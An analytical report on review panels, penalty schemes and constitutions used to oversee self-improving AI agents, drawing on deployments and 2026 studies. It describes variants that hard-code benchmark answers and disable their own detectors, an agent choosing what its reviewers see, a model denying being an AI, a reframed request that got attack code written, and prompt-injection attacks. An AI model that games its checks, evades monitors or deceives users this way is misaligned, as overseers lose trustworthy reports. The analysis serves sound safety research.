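*Hope* is the longest-running Ouroboros agent that its developers have publicly documented. It has talked to people by web chat, voice, email and social media since February 2026 and continues to modify itself.

People in Hope's public channels noticed that it occasionally sent the same message twice. In Ouroboros, public messages can't directly trigger a commit or a restart, and the agent decides whether to act on a complaint like this. Hope traced the problem to a path in its code that could send a message twice, and wrote a guard against exact repeats.

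Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the guard passed review, but they don't reproduce the diff or the reviewers' comments. The guard went through the same process as every core change. Ordinary program code first checks the version number, the boundaries around data and the size of the code. The system then computes a *fingerprint* of the diff, a short code that changes if anything in the diff changes. Next, the panel reviews the diff alongside the constitution. A good reviewer might have asked whether the guard fixed the cause or only hid the symptom, which principle 2 addresses, and whether it would block a legitimate repeat, such as the same answer to two people. Finally, the system checks the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it doesn't match, so the agent can't show the panel one change and adopt another. Once the guard had passed, it became part of the code that handled Hope's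 later messages.

If the panel had blocked the guard, Hope would have kept running its old code. The agent can use the reviewers' objections to revise the change, but any edit cancels the earlier review. Recurring mistakes go into a *pattern register*, which lists each type of error with its cause, number of occurrences and a structural fix. Razzhigaev and colleagues mention no limit on resubmissions, so the agent may get many attempts to persuade the same reviewers.

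If a change passes review and later proves harmful, a recovery procedure can restore any earlier reviewed state of the code from the history stored in Git, the version-control software. The constitution exempts this procedure from review, which seems sensible because an operator may need it when the agent or the panel isn't working. The procedure restores files but can't reverse other actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

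### What the Hope deployment shows

By 6 August 2026, Hope had run for 161 days and dealt with about 3,600 people. Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed self-editing attempts, 1,085 self-modification commits, and a "recent" block rate of 63.5%.

These figures aren't enough to work out how many changes the panel accepted and rejected. If each commit came from one reviewed attempt, the panel would have accepted 71% of attempts over the whole period, whereas a 63.5% block rate throughout would have left only about 556 commits. Perhaps the panel became stricter, the agent's proposals got worse, or the two totals count different things (the commit total seems to come from a public feed and the review figures from an internal export). Razzhigaev and colleagues don't define "recent" or report how many changes were later reverted.

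The block rate suggests that the panel doesn't approve changes automatically, but it doesn't show that the blocked changes were bad. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that detailed prompts can lead model reviewers to find faults in correct code. A reviewer given a diff and a constitution has a detailed prompt, so it may do the same. Measuring whether a panel helps would require checking a sample of its decisions or using the method in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which tests whether the final program is more correct than the original draft and counts the reviewer's fixes and regressions separately.

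In one alarming incident during the deployment, a working copy lost nearly all of its uncommitted files while the agent was doing self-directed work. An existing rescue mechanism activated before an operator reset the system. A gate on commits can't prevent this kind of loss, because the files are gone before there is a commit to review. Razzhigaev and colleagues also report that no recorded episode involved resistance to a shutdown, which is reassuring if the records are complete.

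### Blind spots that the agent and its reviewers share

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share blind spots with the agent. This danger is probably greater at a gate than in ordinary code review, because an agent will usually fix the mistakes it can see before submitting a change. The mistakes that reach the panel are therefore disproportionately ones that a similar model would also miss.

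*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how often two reviewers catch the same errors, though not in a self-improving agent. The test planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In one review each, a fresh session of the same model caught 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 64. Both caught 35 of the same errors, so together they caught 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude together caught 42.7%.

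The other 65 errors got past both Claude and GPT-5.4. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected number would have been

150 × (1 − 56/150) × (1 − 64/150) ≈ 54.

So the two models overlooked the same errors somewhat more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some errors are hard for any reviewer. Song also cites an earlier analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. More accurate reviewers may therefore catch more errors but be less independent of each other than one would expect of models from different developers.

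The evidence that every panel should mix models from different companies is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. On the 29 pieces where both pairs had complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could be chance. Much of the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. On code alone, the fresh Claude session had the best balance of errors caught and false alarms. The outside models also raised some false alarms because they lacked knowledge, mostly by claiming that features or tools mentioned in Claude's work did not exist. Such false alarms could obstruct an agent that adopts new tools soon after their release.

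This was a small study by one author, in Korean, and nobody checked by hand how the software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. The pairing of Claude and GPT-5.4 above was also among the better ones across repeated runs, yet it missed 43% of the errors, and nobody had optimised those errors to get past a reviewer.

### What the panel gets to see

A reviewer also can't object to a conflict with code it never sees. Ouroboros lets the owner choose between two review settings. In *max* mode, another reviewer reads the whole repository and considers how the change fits with the agent's other code, its prompts and its goals. In *low* mode, the system relies only on the panel that reads the diff. That panel could miss a change like the one made by the variant that removed its detector's markers, because the detector was outside the diff.

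Ouroboros records the mode with each reviewed change, but Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many of Hope's changes went through each mode. Without that breakdown, the 1,085 commits can't show whether the wider review caught problems the panel missed.

Even a review of the whole repository may have to leave things out. Hope's published code is 175,755 lines long, and the agent's in-depth reviews of itself began to fail because the material no longer fitted into the model's context. The agent diagnosed the problem and wrote a replacement that selects material partly by how many connections each file has to the rest of the code. The repair was reasonable and also passed review, but it means the agent wrote the rule for what a model sees during those reviews. A small detector that few other files use could rank low and be left out. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't say whether the reviewer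 at the commit gate uses the same selection.

### The missing comparison

Hope is one agent with one history, which Razzhigaev and colleagues list among their limitations. They did not run a copy of it without the review panel. Their self-reported benchmark scores, including 86.74% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after an audit, come from frozen versions of Ouroboros, so they don't show how the panel affected Hope. Without the panel, Hope might have accumulated far more harmful changes, or it might have done just as well with ordinary software tests and an operator who could roll it back.

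Tayebati and colleagues came closer, because they ran their agent both with and without the whole self-modification system. The agent's task scores were higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, though only two differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. But the agent without the system didn't write rules. They note that the missing experiment is one with an agent that writes the same kinds of rules and adopts them immediately.

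For a constitutional critic, the equivalent would be to start several copies of one agent, enforce the panel's verdicts on half of them, and only record the verdicts for the rest. Tests that neither the agents nor the panel had seen could then show which group did more harm or cheated more often, and how much useful improvement the vetoes had prevented.

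## How can a critic lower the score of a harmful or cheating variant?

A gate can only admit or reject, so it treats a variant with one small fault the same way as a variant that has deleted its safeguards. A penalty allows for degrees. The critic gives each variant a violation score c, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, and the loop then compares variants by

F = S − λc,

where S is the task score and λ, the penalty weight, sets the price of a violation. The critic could, for example, set c to the share of test runs in which the variant broke the constitution.

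Suppose an honest variant solves 46% of its tasks and the critic reports few violations, so S = 0.46 and c = 0.05. Another variant has benchmark answers written into its code, which gives it S = 0.62 and c = 0.50.

| Penalty weight λ | F, honest variant | F, cheating variant | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.570 | cheating |
| 0.4 | 0.440 | 0.420 | honest |
| 1.0 | 0.410 | 0.120 | honest |

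The cheating variant loses its lead when λ rises above (0.62 − 0.46) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 0.36. The numerator is what cheating adds to the task score, and the denominator is the extra violation that the critic reports. λ therefore sets how much the task score must rise to offset a given increase in violations. At λ = 0.4, a variant that breaks the constitution in another 10% of its test runs still scores higher overall if it solves more than another 4% of the tasks.

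The loop should apply the critic's penalty when it selects variants. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends security checks at that point, so that later versions don't inherit a high-scoring but unsafe shortcut.

### Setting the weight

A weight λ that stops one cheat may be too low to stop another that raises the score more. If the hard-coded answers had raised the cheating variant's score to 1.00 with the same c, the honest variant would have won only with a λ above 1.2. A designer who tunes λ on mild cheats may therefore set it too low for the cheats that raise the score most, which are the ones selection favours.

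The penalty also has to be larger than the score that variants lose because their safeguards slow them down and make them refuse more requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this loss the *safety tax*.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that evolves programs against a scoring function. In its guidance for the system, Google Cloud warns that if a user writes this function as a score minus a weighted penalty for violating a constraint, AlphaEvolve may reach a higher total by ignoring the constraint. Google Cloud recommends raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions which violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

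That line only instructs the model that writes the candidates. It doesn't change the selection rule, so a candidate that violates it can still win unless the scoring code also rejects violations. The guidance does recommend rejecting programs outright for some faults. For example, the scoring code should return no score for a program that uses forbidden functions such as `eval` or `exec`. The guidance also recommends keeping the scoring logic in a file that the model can't see and checking the winners on held-out data. All of this is practical advice from a vendor, with no measurements to support it.

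A λ just past the switching point may achieve little if the loop picks parents by weighted random draw. If F replaced the task score in the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent-selection formula and neither variant had offspring, the honest variant would have a weight of 0.354 at λ = 0.4 and the cheating one 0.310, so the cheating variant would be picked almost as often. At λ = 1, the weights would be 0.289 and 0.022, and the honest variant would be about 13 times as likely to be picked.

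Too high a weight rewards variants for doing less. A timid variant that turns down anything slightly unusual might have S = 0.30 and c = 0.01. It scores higher than the honest variant once λ exceeds 4. When λ exceeds 9.2, even a variant that refuses every task beats the honest one, because its F is zero and the honest variant's is negative. The honest variant's c of 0.05 may consist entirely of false alarms, in which case a large λ greatly lowers its F because of a small error by the critic.

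Something similar happens when developers train a chatbot with a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares a penalty weight that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the lower weight, nearly half of the unsafe answers to *jailbreak* prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) moved to the safe side of the safety threshold. With the weight at 30, every answer was on the safe side, but many harmless and possibly useful answers lost much of their helpfulness score. The weights differed both in size and in whether they could vary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

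If the critic gives only a yes or no, any λ above 1 ranks every clean variant above every flagged one, because task scores lie between 0 and 1. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to pairs of chatbot answers, where a penalty larger than the gap in helpfulness makes the safe answer win. Very large penalties made training numerically unstable, so the researchers got the same effect by editing the data. They swapped the labels when the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe, and dropped the pair when both were unsafe. A loop that only ranks variants wouldn't have the numerical problem. But with a yes-or-no flag, a trivial breach gets the same penalty as a disastrous one, which gives up the main advantage of a penalty over a gate.

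### Setting a limit instead of a price

The designer can avoid choosing an exchange rate by using a *hard constraint*, a gate that rejects any variant whose violation c is above a fixed limit τ. The loop then looks for the highest S among the remaining variants. With τ = 0.10, the honest variant qualifies and the cheating one doesn't, however many tasks it solves.

A hard constraint gives the loop no reason to lower c further once a variant meets it. A variant with c = 0.09 beats one with c = 0.01 if it solves a single extra task. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe such a constraint as a target rather than a direction. They evolved harnesses for coding agents to write programs that both work and resist attack, and with a hard constraint, security was barely better than with no evolution.

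A third method keeps the limit but uses a price to reach it. The loop raises λ while its best variants exceed the limit and lowers it when they have room to spare. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, do this in a loop that rewrites an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and leaves the model frozen. Each requirement, such as a cap on tool calls or a safety policy, has its own limit τ and weight λ. After each round,

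new λ = λ + β(c̄ − τ),

where c̄ is the average violation among the best current prompts and β sets the size of the step. The weight can't fall below zero or rise above a ceiling. The model that rewrites the prompts also receives the weights, so it can work on the most pressing requirement first.

Suppose that, for the two variants in the earlier example, τ = 0.10, β = 0.5, λ starts at 0.1, and the loop adjusts λ by its single best variant. The cheating variant is 0.40 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.20 a round, to 0.3 and then to 0.5, where the honest variant scores higher. The honest variant is 0.05 under the limit, so λ then falls by 0.025 a round. After six rounds λ is 0.35, and the cheating variant scores higher again if the loop still has it.

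The weight in this example never settles, and even a weight that does may let violations through first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods of this kind do not guarantee zero violations while the weight is adapting. Violations matter more in a loop with an archive, where a variant admitted in an early round can produce new variants in every later round. Dong and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. The obvious precaution is to use the changing weight to guide the search and to refuse to deploy any variant over the limit.

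Someone still has to choose the limit, τ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies a moving weight to chatbot training. The weight rose and fell as expected, and loosening the limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. The trade-off remains, but a tolerable rate of violations is probably easier to argue about than an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness.

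### Keeping the scores apart

The loop can also leave S and c as two separate numbers. Variant a *Pareto-dominates* variant b if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. With these two objectives,

S_a ≥ S_b and c_a ≤ c_b, with at least one of the two strict.

The honest variant dominates a variant with S = 0.44 and c = 0.20 because it solves more tasks with fewer violations. The loop can therefore drop the dominated variant without anyone choosing a λ. The variants that no other variant dominates form the *Pareto front*.

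The front can preserve compromises that no weight would select. For example, a variant with S = 0.52 and c = 0.25 beats the honest variant only if λ is below 0.30 and the cheating one only if λ is above 0.40, so F never ranks it first of the three. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a variant on its worst shortfall. For each objective, they multiply the gap between the variant and the best value seen so far by a weight, then keep the larger result. The variant with the smallest result wins. With a weight of 0.7 on the task score and 0.3 on violations, the compromise wins with 0.070, against 0.112 for the honest variant and 0.135 for the cheating one. They run several weightings side by side and keep the best harness for each. On their benchmarks, though, functionality and security often improved together, so they don't credit their gains to recovering such compromises.

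Pareto dominance is a seriously flawed defence against cheating because the honest variant doesn't dominate the cheating one. The cheating one has the higher task score, so both stay on the front. A variant that refuses everything stays there too if its c is zero and no useful variant also has a c of zero. Dong and colleagues point out that every candidate on a front may break the limits a deployment requires.

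Someone still has to choose a candidate from the Pareto front, and choosing the safest can lower the task score. In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran an agent seven times on each travel-planning request, changing its instructions between runs, and kept the candidates that no other candidate dominated. This improves one answer at a time and makes no lasting change to the agent. With a Gemma model, the agent began with an average task score of 0.748 and a risk score of 0.304. Always choosing the safest candidate cut the risk to 0.063 but also lowered the task score to 0.650. Choosing the best planner gave a task score of 0.871 and a risk of 0.247. Their balanced rule, which first discards candidates that are worse than the original run on task score or safety, gave 0.844 and 0.208.

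### A floor under usefulness and a protected evaluator

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a loop that rewrites whole harnesses to defend an agent against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The loop records usefulness and attack success as separate objectives and never adds them together.

A floor on usefulness is meant to stop variants from achieving safety by refusing tasks. A variant can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the starting harness's successes on every measure of usefulness. The loop keeps the records of variants that fall below the floor, and the models that propose later changes can learn from them, but no later variant inherits their code.

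Because test results are noisy, the loop picks a parent using random draws based on the scores rather than the scores themselves. For a measure on which a variant succeeded s times in n attempts, the loop draws a value from Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). The draws cluster around the observed success rate, and more tightly when n is large. The loop then computes the Pareto front from the drawn values and picks one variant on it at random. It therefore still sometimes picks a variant with slightly lower observed scores.

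On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attacked tasks, the starting harness, running on GPT-4o-mini, let 282 attacks succeed (50.4%). The selected harness let 17 succeed (3.0%). It also completed 28 of 60 tasks without attacks, up from 27, and 219 of the attacked tasks, up from 202. However, it completed only 25 of 28 direct, legitimate requests from users for the actions that attackers would want, while the starting harness completed all 28.

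In Wang and colleagues' reproduction, CaMeL, one of the published defences in the comparison, stopped every attack but completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks. A simple penalty can reward this result. If S is the share of ordinary tasks completed and c the share of attacks that succeed, then at λ = 1 CaMeL gets an F of 0 and the starting harness gets −0.05, so CaMeL would rank higher. The 80% floor would have kept it from becoming a parent.

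The choice of parent also mattered. With 128 attempts each, the Pareto search lowered attack success to 9.3%, picking qualified parents at random lowered it to 19.1%, and always modifying the latest harness lowered it to 28.0%. With the last method, attack success then rose to 44.1% by the end of the run, because the method couldn't return to an earlier, better harness.

The loop also evolved the attacks. A new attack counted only if it succeeded and the agent still finished the user's task, which ruled out attacks that just broke the agent. Wang and colleagues then continued the search with and without these attacks, from the same starting point and with the same budget. Among harnesses at least as useful as the selected one, the lowest number of successful attacks was 17 of 560 when the search included the new attacks and 146 when it didn't. Each condition appears to have been a single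 search, so luck may account for some of the difference.

A variant in this loop can't change its own score. Each variant runs in an isolated process without network access or credentials, and it can read only its own sealed files and Python's standard library. To call the model or a tool, it sends a request to a controller outside the process, where the tasks, tools and scoring code are also kept. On AgentDyn, programs check whether the agent's tool calls achieved the attacker's goal. A Darwin Gödel Machine variant was able to stop its detector from working, but the same trick would not help a variant here.

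This is good evidence that a loop can treat usefulness and safety separately and improve both, but it isn't a test of a constitutional critic, because AgentDyn's checks are programs with a definite right answer and no model judges anything against principles. The search also scored its variants on the same 560 attacks that produced the main result. Moving the harness to a Qwen model cut successful attacks from 180 to 5, which shows that the defence works with another model, though on the same tasks.

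Wang and colleagues' other benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, comes closer, because a separate model judges whether each response is safe. The share of responses judged unsafe fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. The floor permitted that loss, and a floor set at 80% allows an agent to lose up to a fifth of its helpfulness. The isolation protects only the judge's code and inputs, so a variant may still learn to write responses that the judge wrongly passes, as discussed in a later section.

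### Measuring drift from the first answer

In *SAHOO* (March 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues try to control an improvement process by measuring how far its output has drifted. The model, Qwen3-8B, answers a question. The system scores the answer for quality, checks it against a list of constraints and measures its drift, then uses the results to write a prompt asking for a better answer. This can repeat up to 20 times. Sahoo and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but they describe no update to the model's weights and nothing that carries over from one question to the next. By the definition used here, the model is revising an answer and is not a self-improving agent.

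Their *Goal Drift Index* compares the current answer with the model's first one:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meanings. The distributional part compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The structural part covers features such as length, line count and code blocks, and the lexical part compares word frequencies. The researchers fitted the four weights to human labels of substantial drift in a small calibration set and report a threshold of 0.44.

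The constraints include writing valid Python, not fabricating facts and not being overconfident. When the model breaks any of them, the system lists them in the next prompt with an instruction to fix them, and puts more emphasis on ethical constraints than on formatting. Sahoo and colleagues call these penalties, but nothing is subtracted from a score, as λc is in F = S − λc.

The process stops when any of the following happens:

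- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains passes a threshold
- the GDI passes its threshold
- an answer satisfies none of the constraints
- the process reaches the maximum number of cycles

The rule about constraints is weaker than it sounds, because the system scores an answer by the fraction of constraints it satisfies and applies the rule only when that fraction is zero. An answer that invents a fact but satisfies the other constraints doesn't trigger it.

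The tests used 63 questions from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Quality before | Quality after | Mean GDI | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfidence. All of them occurred on truthfulness, where judgement was necessary and quality rose least. The code and mathematics constraints were mostly checkable by a program, so the absence of violations there is little evidence of how the method would handle a principle that needs judgement.

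It is hard to credit the safeguards with any of this, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without them. They say an unguarded version would likely drift more, which is plausible but untested. The quality score comes from comparing each answer with a reference solution, and the next prompt uses that score, so some of the improvement may simply come from telling the model that it was wrong.

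The paper's figures for how the runs ended don't agree either. It reports in one place that 27.5% of the questions converged, and in another that 173 of 189 (91.5%) did. It also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per question, although it says the typical run converged after eight or nine.

The GDI treats resemblance to the model's first answer as alignment, but resemblance is only a proxy. If the first answer repeats a popular myth, the GDI stays at zero as long as the model keeps the myth, and rises if the model replaces it with a correct explanation. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the first half of this problem, that a misaligned baseline would defeat their detector. They also say that a system built to evade the detector might succeed.

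The index would make a poor c in the penalty formula for the same reason. Subtracting λ × GDI from a variant's score would penalize every change, including repairs, and a large enough λ would result in selecting the variant that had changed least. A sudden jump in the index could still justify a closer look at a variant. To decide whether the change was bad, the critic needs a standard other than the agent's past behaviour. In a constitutional critic, that standard has to be the written principles.

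## What should the constitution say, and who may change it?

The principles behind a gate or a penalty can be broad or specific. A broad principle, such as "do not undermine oversight", covers cases its writer did not foresee, but the critic has to decide what counts as undermining. A program can check a specific rule, such as "do not change the marker strings", but such a rule covers very little.

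Zhang and colleagues gave their agents that specific rule when they tried to stop fake tool calls, and node 114 broke it. A program that compared the markers before and after each change would have caught the violation without judgement. But the researchers could write the rule only because they knew how their checker worked. If a variant had left the markers alone and stopped the checker from detecting fake calls some other way, only the broad principle would have applied.

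Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a chatbot. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make the model harder to manipulate. Anthropic still prefers broad principles with reasons attached, except for a few hard bans, because rigid rules can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated.

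That preference concerns a model that Anthropic trains to understand the principles. An improvement loop, by contrast, keeps producing variants and will select those that benefit from any ambiguity, so the advantages of clear rules probably matter more for its critic.

Principles can also conflict. In a project described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. They found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in a model specification, which serves much the same purpose as a constitution.

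### Testing a constitution rule by rule

*Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (Semafor, 2026) describes a study that divided Anthropic's 30,000-word constitution into 205 rules. For each rule, Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an auditor, invented scenarios that might lead a model to break it, then played them out over as many as 30 turns with simulated tools. The researchers scored each transcript on 38 measures, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts to confirm the violations.

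Claude Sonnet 4 broke 15.0% of the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, two generations later, broke 2.0%, or four rules. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from training on the constitution and how much from better training in general. Claude also helped write the rules, ran the audits and confirmed the violations, while humans only spot-checked flagged and unflagged transcripts.

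Most of the violations that disappeared were of clear instructions, such as the ban on helping to attack critical infrastructure. Those that remained tended to occur where the constitution's principles conflict. For example, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but it should generally follow the instructions of the business that deploys it. When a business told Claude Opus 4.6 to play a human employee, the model denied being an AI five times and told the truth only after the customer threatened to close the account. A critic using the same constitution to judge this conversation could cite a principle for either verdict.

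The choice of text also changed the results. GPT-5.2 broke 2.5% of the rules the researchers drew from OpenAI's own specification, but 15.0% of those from Anthropic's constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke 5.6% of OpenAI's rules. Some of the gap reflects disagreement between the companies. For instance, Sonnet revealed a developer's private instructions when a user asked. OpenAI's specification prohibits this, but the researchers thought Anthropic's constitution favoured it.

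A gate could use a similar list, with a set of scenarios for each rule, but passing would show only that a variant had followed the rules in those scenarios. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of its tests. But when the auditor presented a request as training material for security analysts, the same model wrote about 600 lines of code for attacking industrial control systems.

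### Rules that evolved in a game

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) used a search program to write a constitution that guided agents in a simulated society. No critic used the rules to judge self-modification, but the experiment is still a useful comparison of broad and specific wording.

Six agents on a small grid gathered wood, stone and gems for two building projects. They could also send messages, attack or steal. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so only two could survive all 40 turns. Kumar and colleagues rated each society by a stability score,

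S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is the share of the projects completed, V is the share of agents alive at the end and C is the frequency of aggressive acts. Since V can't exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

One constitution told the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote another after reading a description of the game. The search program started with simple rules and had a language model revise them over 30 rounds, keeping those that scored well.

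| Constitution | Projects completed | Agents surviving | Conflict | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The top evolved rule was to deposit any needed resource immediately. Under the broad principles, agents spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and other social acts, often announcing their locations when they could have been working. That share was 0.9% under the evolved rules.

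Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules outperform abstract principles. The evolved rules beat the broad constitution only in productivity, since neither produced any conflict. The broad constitution's principle about harm was also not very vague, since its full text prohibited attacks, theft and sabotage. Claude's version allowed attacks and theft when they were necessary for survival, and it was the only one of the three cooperative constitutions under which agents fought. For a critic concerned with harm, the effect of that exception may be a more useful finding than the advantage of specific rules.

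The comparison also favoured the search. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score. Claude had one attempt, while the evolved constitution was the best of five searches, whose top scores ranged from 0.255 to 0.577.

Evolved rules can also go out of date. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) used a game in which six players contribute tokens to a pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among them. With m = 1.5, contributing benefits the group, and the search found rules requiring players to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. These rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.380 for groups that voted on their own rules and 0.332 for groups with no constitution.

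The researchers then set m to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, and left the evolved rules unchanged. The players went on contributing and punishing. Their score of 0.477 was now the worst, behind 0.536 for the groups that voted and 0.513 for those with no constitution. (The ranking deserves some caution. The paper describes productivity in this game as use of the pool, so it isn't obvious why contributing less should raise the score.)

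When agents voted on their rules, they never proposed paying to punish a free-rider in 30 runs across three games. One voted rule set a 5% penalty for low contributions, but it relied on the players to comply. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members. If that holds for self-improving agents, a constitution they wrote for themselves might contain sensible aims but no way to enforce them.

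Competition is another way to test a constitution. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) evolved one set of rules for cooperators and another for free-riders, with each side adapting to the other. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782. These scores come from a single run with two random seeds per evaluation, though runs with other multipliers ended similarly. The researchers did not test the cooperators' final rules against new opponents and don't claim that the rules are more robust.

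In their failed grid-game setup, the search rewarded each side only for its own score, and the supposed attackers learned to build productively and mostly left their opponents alone. They became adversaries only when the search rewarded the gap between the two scores. A constitution can therefore appear to survive an attack when nothing has tested it.

### Principles that cost something

In those games, a search program or a vote changed the rules. Chassang (2026) asks in *Interactive Alignment* which principles last when agents revise their own constitutions and the most successful agents multiply.

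In his model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, so they have to trade to make beer. Each agent sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. New farms go to agents in proportion to what they invest, and each new farm inherits the constitution of the agent that won it. If every trade goes ahead, an agent that gives humans half its beer gains farms half as fast as one that gives nothing. Selection therefore works against sharing even if no agent is hostile to humans.

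Agents could protect sharing by refusing to trade with anyone who doesn't share. But while nearly everyone shares, an agent that drops this trading rule loses nothing, so the rule can disappear and leave the population vulnerable to selfish agents. Chassang solves this with a recursive rule. Agents refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't have the same rule, including its requirement to refuse those who lack it. A population that follows this rule can drive out a few deviants of any kind.

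The protection depends on numbers. If u is the share of selfish agents, and the enforcers trade only with each other, the average amounts that each type can invest are

selfish: u, and enforcers: (1 − s)(1 − u).

With s = 0.5, the two are equal when u is one third. Beyond that point, the selfish agents grow faster. Mutations keep occurring, so sooner or later a run of them takes the population past one third, and the enforcers then need a two-thirds majority to recover. For a population of N farms in which mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the enforcers' long-run share is

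(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

With s = 0.5 and only ten farms, that is about 0.2%.

Chassang proposes a solution, *pragmatic* enforcement, in which agents share, and refuse trades with outsiders, only when their own type is common enough. In the version he analyses, they refuse outsiders when they make up at least half of the population, and share above a threshold no lower than 1/(2 − s), which is two thirds when s = 0.5. If their only rivals are selfish agents and mutations are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

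He tested approximate versions of these constitutions with 100 farms run by an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, in ten runs of 100 rounds each. After every round, each agent revised its constitution, which was also its only memory of which seeds grew well. For each agent, there was also a 25% chance per round that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
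|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99.1% |
| Share, and refuse those who don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 91.8% |
| Recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 76.5% |

Recursive enforcement kept the agents sharing for longer, but it blocked so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer than under the simpler rule. Pragmatic enforcement did better on both measures. Sharing still declined under every constitution, and under the first three the average had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. The revision prompt told the agents to keep what they had unless they could merge principles without losing information. The principles seldom vanished, but they became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds.

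The model assumes that agents can read each other's constitutions, that they need each other to produce anything, and that humans have no control after the start. The last assumption doesn't hold in an improvement loop with an outside critic. In the farming game, punishment weakens as violators multiply, because fewer enforcers remain to refuse them. A critic that the agents can't edit could keep rejecting violators however many there were, so enforcement need not have this tipping point. That also removes the main reason for pragmatic enforcement, which would be dangerous for a critic to copy because it suspends principles just when most agents are breaking them.

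### A fixed text or an amendable one

Chassang's result is a good argument for not letting the agent amend the constitution. A loop that kept whichever amendments raised the benchmark score would tend to remove the principles that reduce performance most, and these may be the ones that restrain the agent most.

A fixed constitution also makes generations comparable. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what it measures. Likewise, a variant with a lower violation score than its parent may be safer, or its constitution may contain fewer rules.

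But a permanently fixed text preserves its mistakes. The conflicting instructions on whether Claude may pose as a human are a fault in the text, and no amount of training can satisfy both. The evolved rules in the token game show what can happen when a text isn't updated as circumstances change. A loop is especially likely to have this problem because it creates tools and workflows that the constitution's writers never saw.

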